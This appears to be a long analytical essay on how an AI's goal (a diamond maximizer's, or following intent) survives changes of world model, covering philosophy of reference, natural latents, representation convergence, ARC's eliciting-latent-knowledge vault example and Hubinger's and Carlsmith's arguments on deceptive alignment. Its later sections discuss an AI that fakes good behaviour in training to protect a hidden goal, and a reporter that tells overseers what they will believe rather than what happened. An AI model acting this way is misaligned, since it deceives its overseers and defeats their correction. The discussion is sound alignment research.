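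Dai thinks human values also depend on a rough everyday model, which divides the world into oneself, other people and "dumb matter". In that model, pain works like a label attached to a person. Being selfish is easy, since it only requires treating one object in the model differently from the others. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

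Most people have heard that everything consists of particles, yet they keep functioning. Dai thinks this is because they never translate their values into terms of particles. They keep the everyday model and use physics only to improve certain predictions, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai considers this clever but doubts it will work in a future where someone may have a huge number of copies, or several minds may merge into one.

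A designer could try the same approach with a diamond maximizer by leaving its everyday concept of diamond unchanged and letting it use physics for engineering. The maximizer would still need a way to tell when the everyday concept applies. A commenter on Dai's post suggests deriving this from how the model works. One process turns the physical world into a person's everyday model, and a second turns that model into a judgement of value. Running them in sequence gives a value for any physical state without having to define anything in terms of particles. But the first process makes mistakes. If a good glass imitation shows up as "diamond" in the everyday model, the combined process gives the glass the value of diamond.

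The wiki of the forum LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Dai doubts this, because someone who stops believing in gods still has a self, other people and matter in their model, which is a much smaller change than switching to a model made of particles. Pärnpuu's version of the example supports Dai, since his former believer may go on helping the poor and merely find a new reason for doing so. But the size of a change in the model can be a poor guide to its effect on a goal. A commenter pointed out that if someone had ranked avoiding God's displeasure above everything else, removing God from their model would leave every decision to considerations that had hardly mattered before.

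Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if something you value turns out to consist of certain parts, you should by default value those parts in the same way. Its example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might despair because physics contains no fundamental warmth, but they could equally conclude that warm water contains exactly what they always wanted and that they now know what it is made of.

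This argument is advice, not a prediction about how agents behave. Arbital grants that an agent that stops caring about heat is consistent afterwards, and so is one that comes to care about moving particles. A confused agent can't choose between these outcomes by aiming for consistency alone. The argument is an appeal to people who haven't yet settled on a rule and would find it strange to end up valuing nothing.

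The default also needs care when the old belief was a mistake. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had built a moral theory around it. After learning the truth, the species could look for the closest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. According to Arbital, it would do better to go back to the feelings about warmth that it had before anyone mentioned caloric, and attach those to the new physics. People can often do this because their explicit theories grew out of earlier feelings. A diamond maximizer whose goal is a line of code has no earlier feelings to return to, so if the line mentions something that doesn't exist, the maximizer can only look for the nearest match or give up.

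Sometimes what seemed to be one thing turns out to be two. If the species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fireplace, it would have to decide whether to value both or only one. Arbital says the default could be to value both, but the discovery might also change how people feel about them. Dai worries that no way of translating human values will be principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary answers. A commenter thought the problem was instead that many different translations would meet any reasonable list of requirements.

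### Did the old goal have one correct translation?

Philosophers of science have similarly argued for decades about whether a theory's words already referred to something in the theory that replaced it, or whether scientists chose what those words would refer to.

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), held that ordinary usage can fix what a word refers to before anyone understands what that thing is. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth already meant H₂O, because people used the word for whatever had the same underlying nature as the liquid around them. A traveller who brought XYZ back to Earth and called it water would have been mistaken,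 even if chemists took decades to notice.

On this view, a goal can have a correct translation long before anyone can find it. Chemists established only in the late eighteenth century that diamond is carbon, but a jeweller who wanted diamonds in 1700 already wanted crystals of carbon. A programmer might therefore show the agent samples of diamond and tell it to make more of whatever they are, instead of describing type 6 atoms.

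Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), doubted that samples settle as much as Putnam thought. One of his examples is heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. It looks like ordinary water, but it freezes at almost 4 degrees Celsius, and large amounts of it are harmful to many living things. Whether it has the same underlying nature as the liquid in lakes depends on whether only the number of protons matters or the neutrons matter as well. LaPorte argued that nothing about the earlier use of "water" settled this. Chemists now count heavy water as a kind of water, but they could have decided otherwise without making a mistake.

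His account of jade is similar. Chinese carvers had worked with nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma. According to LaPorte, they could tell that the new stone was different but came to call it jade. If they had refused, they wouldn't have been wrong about what their word meant. An agent that had been maximizing jade before the first shipment would have had no correct answer to whether jadeite counted as jade.

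A goal defined by samples of diamond has a similar gap. About one carbon atom in ninety is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12, so any natural diamond contains plenty of it, and an agent told to copy the samples has some reason to include it. Natural diamonds are far too old to have kept the carbon-14 they formed with, so the samples leave it unclear whether the agent may use carbon-14.

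A more severe case comes from Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Newton's physics has a single quantity called mass. Relativity has two that could replace it. An object's rest mass is the same for all observers. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed v and equals

rest mass / √(1 − v²/c²).

Newton believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. He also believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving, which is true of rest mass. Neither quantity has both properties. Field concluded that there is no fact about which one Newton was referring to, and that Newton's word "mass" "partially denoted" both. On Field's account, a sentence of Newton's about mass is true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

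Suppose an agent that models the world with Newton's physics wants to make a cannonball as massive as possible. It welds on more iron and doesn't fire the ball, because in its model speed doesn't affect mass. Then it learns relativity. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the ball's relativistic mass is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times its rest mass. If the goal meant relativistic mass, the agent should accelerate the ball, and if it meant rest mass, it should keep welding. The agent's past behaviour fits both interpretations. One can resist Field's conclusion by arguing that rest mass was always the better match, because physicists can still define momentum as "mass times velocity" if they redefine velocity instead. But then the agent has to know which of Newton's beliefs to keep, and the goal "as massive as possible" doesn't specify that.

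The right end of the corridor was a small version of this problem, because two descriptions that always agreed in the old model no longer agreed in the new one. The agent's eyesight gave it a reason to prefer one of them, but Newton had no observation that would have distinguished the two kinds of mass.

Diamond is easier to redefine than mass because one candidate fits everything the old theory implied. Carbon-12 makes the right bonds, and its atoms are all alike. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between rival replacements, only decide how much further to extend the word. Still, if LaPorte is right, the original goal didn't determine that extension. The goal looked completely definite because it settled every distinction the old model could express, and this distinction hadn't been discovered yet.

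### When the doubtful cases matter

Readers of Dai's post disagreed about how much trouble this causes. One remarked that learning about atoms hadn't made it any harder to eat apples. Another granted that there might be "weird boundary cases" but didn't find applying morality a daily struggle. Someone replied by asking when a fetus or a baby can feel pain, and whether animals can, which are not obscure questions.

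The reply is mostly right for diamond. Nearly 99 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12 and almost all the rest is carbon-13, while carbon-14 makes up only about one part in a trillion even in living things. An agent that turned all the available carbon into diamond would get almost the same total whether or not it counted carbon-14.

But a maximizer will seek out doubtful cases, or create them, whenever they yield more utility for the same resources. Suppose an ordinary case scores 1 and uses one unit of resources, while a doubtful one scores 0.5 and uses a quarter of a unit. The doubtful case yields 2 points of utility per unit, so the agent makes nothing else. De Blanc's method can produce partial credit, but partial credit doesn't prevent this.

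Carbon-14 could become such a case, but how much this doubtful isotope matters depends on a seemingly unrelated choice about how the goal counts diamond over time. Neutrons turn nitrogen into carbon-14, so an agent with plenty of nitrogen could make its own. Each atom would last about 8,270 years on average before decaying back into nitrogen. If the goal adds up diamond over a billion years, a carbon-12 atom contributes about 120,000 times as much, so making carbon-14 is probably a waste of effort. If only the amount on a final date counts, that advantage disappears, because the agent can make its carbon-14 shortly before the date.

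The boundary matters far more for a goal that counts persons than for one that counts diamond. An agent that maximized the number of persons would look for the qualifying mind that needed the fewest resources. If minds that needed a third of the resources of a human mind counted as persons under its rule, it could make three times as many by making only those. Almost everyone in its universe would then be a borderline case. A diamond maximizer has less incentive to seek out borderline cases, because each carbon atom counts at most once.

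The usual examples may also make translation look easier than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018) argues that descriptions of these crises mostly use cases where the resolution people would want is fairly obvious. Relativity provides a less obvious case. Suppose a Newtonian agent wants as much diamond as possible to exist at one particular moment. In relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. If one observer sees two stocks of diamond, ten light years apart, as peaking simultaneously, another who travels from one toward the other at 60 per cent of the speed of light finds that the peaks are 7.5 years apart. The agent has to choose which observer's definition of the moment to use, and the choice affects every distant diamond, including ordinary ones. The practical effect may be small. At the more usual relative speed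 of 300 kilometres a second, the disagreement across a whole galaxy is about a hundred years, so an agent could meet the goal for all such observers by building its stocks a century early.

Mistakes in translation could be hard to spot, because a goal that still covers the ordinary cases would pass most tests. LessWrong's wiki warns that a change of ontology could go unnoticed until something goes wrong. A diamond maximizer could act conservatively by counting only what is clearly diamond, and it would lose very little. If it excluded every kind of carbon except carbon-12, it would give up about one per cent of its material. But people who treated "person" the same way, and ignored every mind they weren't sure about, might be disregarding the pain of animals and infants.

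## Will every good world model contain the concept of diamond?

An agent could change world models with little trouble if every good model contained a concept of diamond. The agent could find the concept in its new model and keep pursuing diamonds, and programmers could find it in a model the agent had learned.

If "every" is taken literally, the answer is no. A table that listed every possible history of observations, each with the observation that comes next, would predict perfectly without containing any concepts. The discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification* includes this example, with the caveat that the table wouldn't fit inside the universe. Real models have to be far smaller, so they must summarize what they observe, but they might do so in very different ways.

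### Caring about what nobody observes

A jeweller can see a stone sparkle and measure how well it conducts heat, but has to infer whether it is diamond. Whether it is diamond is therefore a latent variable, something a model infers but doesn't observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. The happiness of Hibbard's unseen dogs is an example of such a variable.

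Latent variables belong to a model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI could do to help.

The AI also can't rely on people's judgements alone. If it shows them pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will probably overlook a genocide that none of the pictures shows, so the AI may conclude that people object only to genocides that appear in the news. To avoid this, it has to aim at what is really happening, described in terms of the variables people care about. But it will inherit people's mistakes if it uses their world model, and a better model of its own may not contain those variables.

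Within a world model, a variable such as "diamond" seems to point at something in the world. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, the variable corresponds to in the world or in another model. Wentworth thinks this problem, rather than the values themselves, is the hard part of aligning AI with human values. A diamond maximizer faces it even though it values only one thing. A goal about conduct, such as acting only with consent, faces it too, because consent is also a latent variable, which people infer from a nod or a signature.

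Some variables in a world model seem to correspond to something in the world. Wentworth says that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognize the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree tells you about others. The same is true of diamond, since anyone who has tested a few diamonds can predict how hard the next one will be.

### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this optimism. It holds that many kinds of minds in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of that environment are much more useful than others. Unlike Lewis's theory of natural properties, it is a claim about which concepts learning systems will find.

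Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite several kinds of evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and engineers can successfully merge parts of different networks. The evidence from babies only weakly supports convergence between very different minds, because babies have the same kind of brain and senses as the adults who teach them.

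Their main contribution is a theorem about when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob have different models of the same world, and there are two things they can both observe, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common. Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
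- **Redundancy.** Either observable is enough by itself to determine the value of Alice's latent variable.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, learning how molecules move in one portion gives you almost no further information about how they move in a distant portion.

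If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can in principle work out hers. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that among variables satisfying mediation, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially accounts for what the two share. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition.

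Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. Write Λ_A for Alice's variable and Λ_B for Bob's. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The left side is the uncertainty left about Alice's variable once Bob's is known. On the right, ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observable leaves about Alice's variable, and ε_med measures how far Bob's variable is from perfect mediation.

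### Samples from one crystal

Suppose someone grinds up a crystal that is equally likely to be ordinary diamond or lonsdaleite. Alice's latent variable is the lattice type, which has one bit of uncertainty. A quick test of a single grain gives the wrong type one time in ten, and the errors are independent. We know only that Bob's variable accounts for all the correlation between the test results, so ε_med is 0.

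If X₁ and X₂ are tests of one grain each, either test leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lattice. The bound is then 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a one-bit variable. Suppose instead that each observable is the results from a pile of 15 grains. The majority in a pile is wrong only about once in 30,000 crystals, so a pile leaves at most 0.0005 bits and the bound falls to about 0.001 bits. Bob's variable then almost completely determines the lattice, even if his model has no word for "lattice". Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way, for instance by treating a thousand rolls of a die as two lots of 500.

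Real grains from one crystal also share other features, such as how much nitrogen they contain. If the tests also detected nitrogen, lattice type would no longer account for everything the piles had in common, so it wouldn't be a natural latent by itself. But it would still be a function of Bob's variable, because that half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable be redundant.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that Bob's model represents the lattice type. If Bob's variable is just the raw test results from one pile, the theorem implies only that someone could work out the lattice type from those results. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited capacity will often tend to store a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that accounts for what the observables share. They present this as an intuition, and haven't proved it.

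Natural latents also don't always exist. Exact ones require that some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and that the two observables are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that even when natural latents exist, the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) are less optimistic about what AI models will look like inside. They doubt that an AI will replace our physics with a deeper physics, the mismatch that philosophers usually imagine. They worry more about "messy" differences, in which the AI's variables don't resemble anything a person would call an abstraction. They accept that large language models may think mostly in human concepts, but say that some of the models' thinking may be quite alien and have no short explanation.

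For conduct goals, an instruction may be close to a natural latent if the sender's email and the recipient's notes each show what the sender asked for. But what the sender took for granted may not be clear from either one.

### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), it assumes an ideal representation of the world's statistical structure and predicts that models will approach it as they grow and improve. Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same pieces of data close together.

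A stronger test is to translate between models without any matched examples to learn from. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce lists that look unrelated, even for the same text. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones. For the models Granite and GTE, the average cosine between their lists for the same text was 0.01.

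Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million short passages from one model and a different million from the other, so it never saw the same passage in both forms. They rewarded it for producing lists that looked like the target model's own, for recovering the original after a round trip, and for preserving the relations between passages. To test it, they translated a text's list and checked whether the closest list in the target model belonged to the same text. These are the results from Granite to GTE:

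| Text | Average cosine | Correct text came first | Average rank of correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and encyclopedia answers, as in training | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Tweets | 0.85 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Medical records | 0.85 | 8% | 346 |

The tests on encyclopedia text had 8,192 candidates, so guessing would have ranked the correct text about 4,100th on average. The result is impressive evidence of shared structure, because the translator could use nothing else. But training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Some pairs of models were also alike from the start. With GTE and a model called Stella, the correct text came first essentially every time without any translation.

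The medical records are the most informative case for diamond. The average cosine similarity was as high as for tweets, but the translation usually matched the wrong patient. Patient records probably resemble one another so closely that a small error is enough to mix them up. The errors may have occurred because the translator hadn't trained on medical text, but they show that a high average similarity didn't guarantee that the translation preserved fine distinctions.

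*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the original evidence for convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they showed that similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to convergence when models are larger or when a comparison combines scores across many layers. They corrected for this by measuring the scores that shuffled data produced. After the correction, measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

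Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can make the overall trend disappear when researchers apply it to the best score across layers, and concluded that the question of overall convergence remains open. Both sides accept that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks scored higher than trained ones on a standard measure of similarity (0.864 against 0.612). Some of the similarity between trained models must therefore come from their common design. A high score isn't enough to establish shared concepts, though this result doesn't rule them out.

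Models might also share concepts because they have learned which words tend to occur together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that related concepts clustered together in three, but true synonyms with different wording clustered in only one. If the models had converged on meaning, they should have grouped the synonyms too.

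By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Most of this work concerns text and images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored the hypothesis for models that predict the effects of actions, the kind a diamond maximizer would need.

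Two world models could represent similarity to diamond identically and still classify borderline cases differently. Suppose both arrange a thousand samples of carbon in the same order, from most to least like diamond, with the same distances between them. One counts the first 600 as diamond and the other counts the first 700. A maximizer using the second model might fill the universe with whichever of the extra hundred was easiest to make.

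Averages can hide such disagreements. Wentworth and Lorell discuss a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The first batch leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails will be more common in the second. But almost all of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6 per cent of coins that are nearly fair, where the first batch does little to predict the second.

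If a network's internal state responds to both diamonds and convincing fakes, it is unclear whether the state represents "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between models can't answer such questions, and that one has to look at how a system uses its representations to perform tasks. Two similar models could both mistake fakes for diamonds.

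Text models may well share the concepts "instruction" and "consent" as widely as they share "diamond", since people write about all three. But these experiments don't show that the models would classify a disputed case of consent the same way.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues ask how to get an AI to report what its model contains. In their example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. The AI picks actions that lead to footage people like.

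Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases, where people can provide correct answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people can't judge.

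At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on the simple cases:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether its location is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

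When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no such cases, because human labellers would have got them wrong. If the data did include some mislabelled cases, training would favour the simulator, which reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

Better data helps only up to a point. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits one that the observers don't think of. A reporter that imitates the observers will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses will match the operator's labels, and will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

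A preference for simplicity might favour the translator, because answering even one question requires the simulator to have a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator needs only the connection between one human concept and the predictor's variables. To exploit this difference, Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single question.

The simulator's length depends only on the human model and on how to read the footage, so it stays the same however elaborate the predictor becomes. The translator gets longer as the predictor's variables get further from ours, for example if they describe molecules, atoms or fields instead of solid objects. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and the translator takes fifty thousand for a predictor with familiar variables and two million for a very alien one. A preference for short programs then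 selects the translator for the familiar predictor but the simulator for the alien one, even though the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" is equally short in both cases.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the example with layers of physics isn't very realistic, and that the layers can't go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing neural networks, since their inner workings are so complicated.

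The claim that a diamond goal is short once a system has a world model may fail if the model has no concept of diamond. An earlier example allowed twenty bits to pick out that concept, which assumed that the model contained it. If diamond is instead spread across millions of variables that mean nothing to us, K(goal | world model) has to include the translator. Natural latents wouldn't necessarily make the translator short, because the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists.

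Favoring fast reporters might work better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to work through the human model for every question. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising than penalizing length, but it works only if the training cases are hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalizing reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, while the simulator needs the footage. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. A bad reporter can say the diamond is safe as soon as it is clear that people will believe so, before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

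Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Two situations can produce identical footage even though the diamond is missing in only one of them, and the simulator gives the same answer in both while the translator doesn't. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by making its answers partly random.

A reporter that answers "Did the patient consent?" could also pass training by translating or by simulating, and the two methods would give different answers if a doctor had deceived the patient too skilfully for observers to notice.

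### Can identification be automatic?

*Implications of automated ontology identification* questions whether any method could solve the vault problem from a limited set of simple cases. It defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that produces a reporter guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the simple set.

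The post argues that these modest guarantees lead to an implausible result. One could add the newly answered cases to the simple set, train a new predictor and reporter on the larger set, and repeat. If a suitable predictor is always available, this process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. A few easy examples would then determine how to apply "diamond" in situations nobody has imagined. The post takes this as a reason to doubt that such methods exist, but acknowledges that it isn't a formal proof that they can't.

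Commenters found several gaps. One commenter imagined a reporter that judges Hungarian essays of up to 100,000 characters. In each round, it could learn to handle essays with one more blank space at the end. It would keep improving forever without learning a single new word, so answering at least one new case per round isn't enough to reach every case.

Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, is that repetition can't create information that wasn't in the original examples. If a reporter is only 99 per cent certain of each new answer, and each answer depends on the one before, its confidence after a hundred steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The reply was to train several reporters on different sensors and accept only the answers they agree on. But another commenter constructed a set of predictors that make the same mistakes,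 so agreement between them adds nothing. The post's defence is that the examples may already contain enough information, in which case repetition only extracts it.

A third group of comments is about when the reporter has to answer. The post starts with questions that have a definite answer, but the doubts it raises are mostly about situations where the question has become ambiguous. A commenter suggested letting the reporter answer "ambiguous" in such cases, such as when someone has taken the diamond apart and reassembled it. A planner could then choose plans for which the answer is a clear "yes".

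The reporter would still have to recognize which cases are ambiguous. In the discussion's example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. The dog looks healthy and its organs work, but it starves because its molecules have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. Someone who knew nothing about molecular handedness wouldn't think to ask about it. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and a reporter that knows only geometry has no reason to treat reflecting it differently.

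If the robot reflects a diamond instead, nothing we value about it changes. One commenter replied that some extensions must be safe without any knowledge of our values, such as those that follow logically from the examples. "Diamond" probably has more of these safe extensions than "healthy dog", because whether something is a diamond depends on how its atoms are arranged and not on what it can eat. Consent seems more like "healthy dog", since whether a new kind of agreement counts depends on why people think consent matters.

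## Once the concept is learned, what does it cost to make it the goal?

A network could have an excellent concept of diamond without having any tendency to make diamonds. For diamond to become the goal, something in the network has to connect the concept to its choice of actions, and this connection has its own description length. If the connection's description is much shorter for diamond than for "what the operator intends", training that favours simplicity may still favour diamond as the goal, even in a network that understands both concepts.

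### The shortest objective wins

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger's comparison of gold coins with a complicated training objective depends on the competing systems differing only in their goals. He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a system must fully understand what the developers want to do well on them. Every candidate then needs much the same world model and the same optimizer, the part that searches for good plans. He doesn't insist that real networks divide neatly into these parts, but he expects his conclusions to apply even if they don't.

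He compares three kinds of system that would all behave perfectly in training:

- One has the whole training objective written into it.
- One has a pointer, such as "whatever the developers want", and uses its world model to find out what that is.
- One wants something unrelated, such as gold coins over the long term. It works out that behaving well now is the way to get coins later.

A more complicated training objective takes more bits to write out. A pointer to the objective is shorter, but Hubinger thinks it also gets longer as the objective gets more complicated. The goal "gold coins over the long term" stays the same length whatever the developers are training for, because a system with that goal works out what they want while it runs instead of storing it. If the training objective is complicated enough, the gold-coin system is therefore the simplest of the three.

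Hubinger gives two reasons for caution. First, the gold-coin system is slower because it has to reason from coins to good behaviour on every task, and training may also favour speed. Second, the argument assumes that training ends up in much the same place whatever route it takes. In 2022 he leaned slightly toward that view but thought the opposite was still quite possible.

Pointing a model at what the developers want is hard because the pointer could mean whatever a particular person says, whatever the person in a particular chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. These usually agree, but a model that follows the wrong one loses reward in any training case where they don't. Hubinger compares this with a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is normally its mother, but not if a person hatched the egg.

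### A million parameters, then fifty

Carlsmith answered this in 2023 with some rough arithmetic about models of GPT-4's generation, which he took to have around a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then

1% × 10¹² ÷ 10,000 = 10⁶,

or a million parameters for each concept. A system that did without the concept of honesty would save about a millionth of its capacity.

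The calculation is right, but it gives an average, and Carlsmith treats it as a maximum for honesty. Honesty could use more parameters than average if other concepts used fewer. Concepts in a network probably also share parameters, so the parameters can't be divided cleanly among them. This hardly affects his point, because even a concept that used a hundred times the average would use only a ten-thousandth of the model. He also thinks 10,000 concepts is a low estimate, since a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. At that number, the average would be 20,000 parameters.

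The gold-coin system has to understand honesty in order to fake it, so its world model must contain the concept, just as an honest system's does. The remaining question is how much complexity it adds to make the concept a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese aesthetic that finds beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but he doubts that someone who understands both needs many more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

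To put an upper limit on the difference, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could serve as goals. Each could have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient labeling system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing at an average concept takes at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

This sum is also right, and 2⁵⁰ is a very high estimate. It is about a thousand times the number of parameters, so the model couldn't store that many concepts separately. Labels for 500,000 concepts need only 19 bits, and labels for 10,000 need 14. However, the limit applies to the average label length, so an unusual concept could have a longer label if common ones had shorter labels. Carlsmith assumes that the label for the developers' goal is about average in length. All of these figures are assumed rather than measured,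 and he expects the details to be tricky.

### Are fifty bits few or many?

Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so only because simpler algorithms leave more parameters for other work, 50 out of a trillion make practically no difference. But training might instead resemble AIXI, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. A goal 50 bits shorter would then be favoured by 2⁵⁰ to 1, however large the rest of the model was.

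Much smaller differences could matter too. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered database, with the developers' goal at location 12,634 and some goals that would motivate deception at locations 1 to 100. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has seven. A pointer to location 100 is therefore seven digits shorter, which saves seven parameters on one view of training and gives it an advantage of 2⁷, or 128 to 1, on the other.

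A result called the Levin bound seems to support the second view. It concerns the probability p(f) that a network with randomly chosen parameters computes a function f:

p(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. The bound limits how probable a complicated function can be, but it doesn't guarantee that simple functions reach their own limit. If c is in the thousands and two goals differ in complexity by 50 bits, the bound allows either one to be more probable. Carlsmith suspects that the result is nearly empty, because any way of choosing parameters at random makes some functions more likely than others, and one can always invent a code that gives the likely ones short descriptions.

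Even on the view that gives bits the most weight, diamond has an advantage over intent only if its pointer is shorter. The database picture leaves open which concepts have low numbers, and therefore short pointers. They could be the concepts with short definitions in physics, the ones that take the fewest parameters to store, or the ones the model uses most often. If the most-used concepts have the lowest numbers, intent would have the advantage in a system trained to follow instructions.

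The number of possible unintended goals can be a reason to worry about them, even if every one is more complicated than obedience. Suppose that obedience has a 14-bit pointer, that a thousand odd material goals each have a 20-bit pointer, and that every extra bit halves a goal's chances. Each material goal is then 64 times less likely than obedience, but together they are about 16 times more likely. Carlsmith calls this kind of reasoning a counting argument and keeps it separate from arguments about simplicity.

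### The gap closes from both sides

Once a model has learned the concepts of diamond and intent, diamond's shorter definition in physics no longer gives it an advantage. Suppose defining diamond in terms of particles takes 5,000 bits and defining intent takes 500,000. In a model with 500,000 concepts, including these two, a 19-bit label can pick out either one, at least if the model stores each concept in a form that a label can refer to.

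The diamond goal still requires roughly 100 bits of choices about time, space and risk. This is a disadvantage compared with an agent that judges one request at a time, which can leave out most of those choices but still has to settle whose requests count.

Carlsmith uses his hydrogen maximizer to test the simplicity argument. If simplicity alone determined an AI's goals, training that never involved hydrogen could produce such a system. But people who expect AI systems to scheme usually predict goals with some connection to training. For example, they might predict that an AI trained on gold coins will want to collect gold things forever. Human goals also fit the hydrogen prediction badly, since they are clearly related to survival and reproduction. Carlsmith concedes that evolution's outcome probably does depend on the path it took, so humans may be weak evidence about a process whose outcome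 doesn't.

The test also raises a problem for diamond, which is physically more complicated than hydrogen. Someone who relies on simplicity alone should predict hydrogen as the goal, and someone who expects goals to stay close to training has no reason to predict either, unless the training involved diamonds. Diamond is a good example of a goal that is easy to define, but not necessarily a likely one.

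Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken one motive for scheming. A system might behave well in training to protect its real goal from change. Carlsmith points out that if training kept simplifying that goal anyway, good behaviour wouldn't protect it.

### What a pointer has to get right

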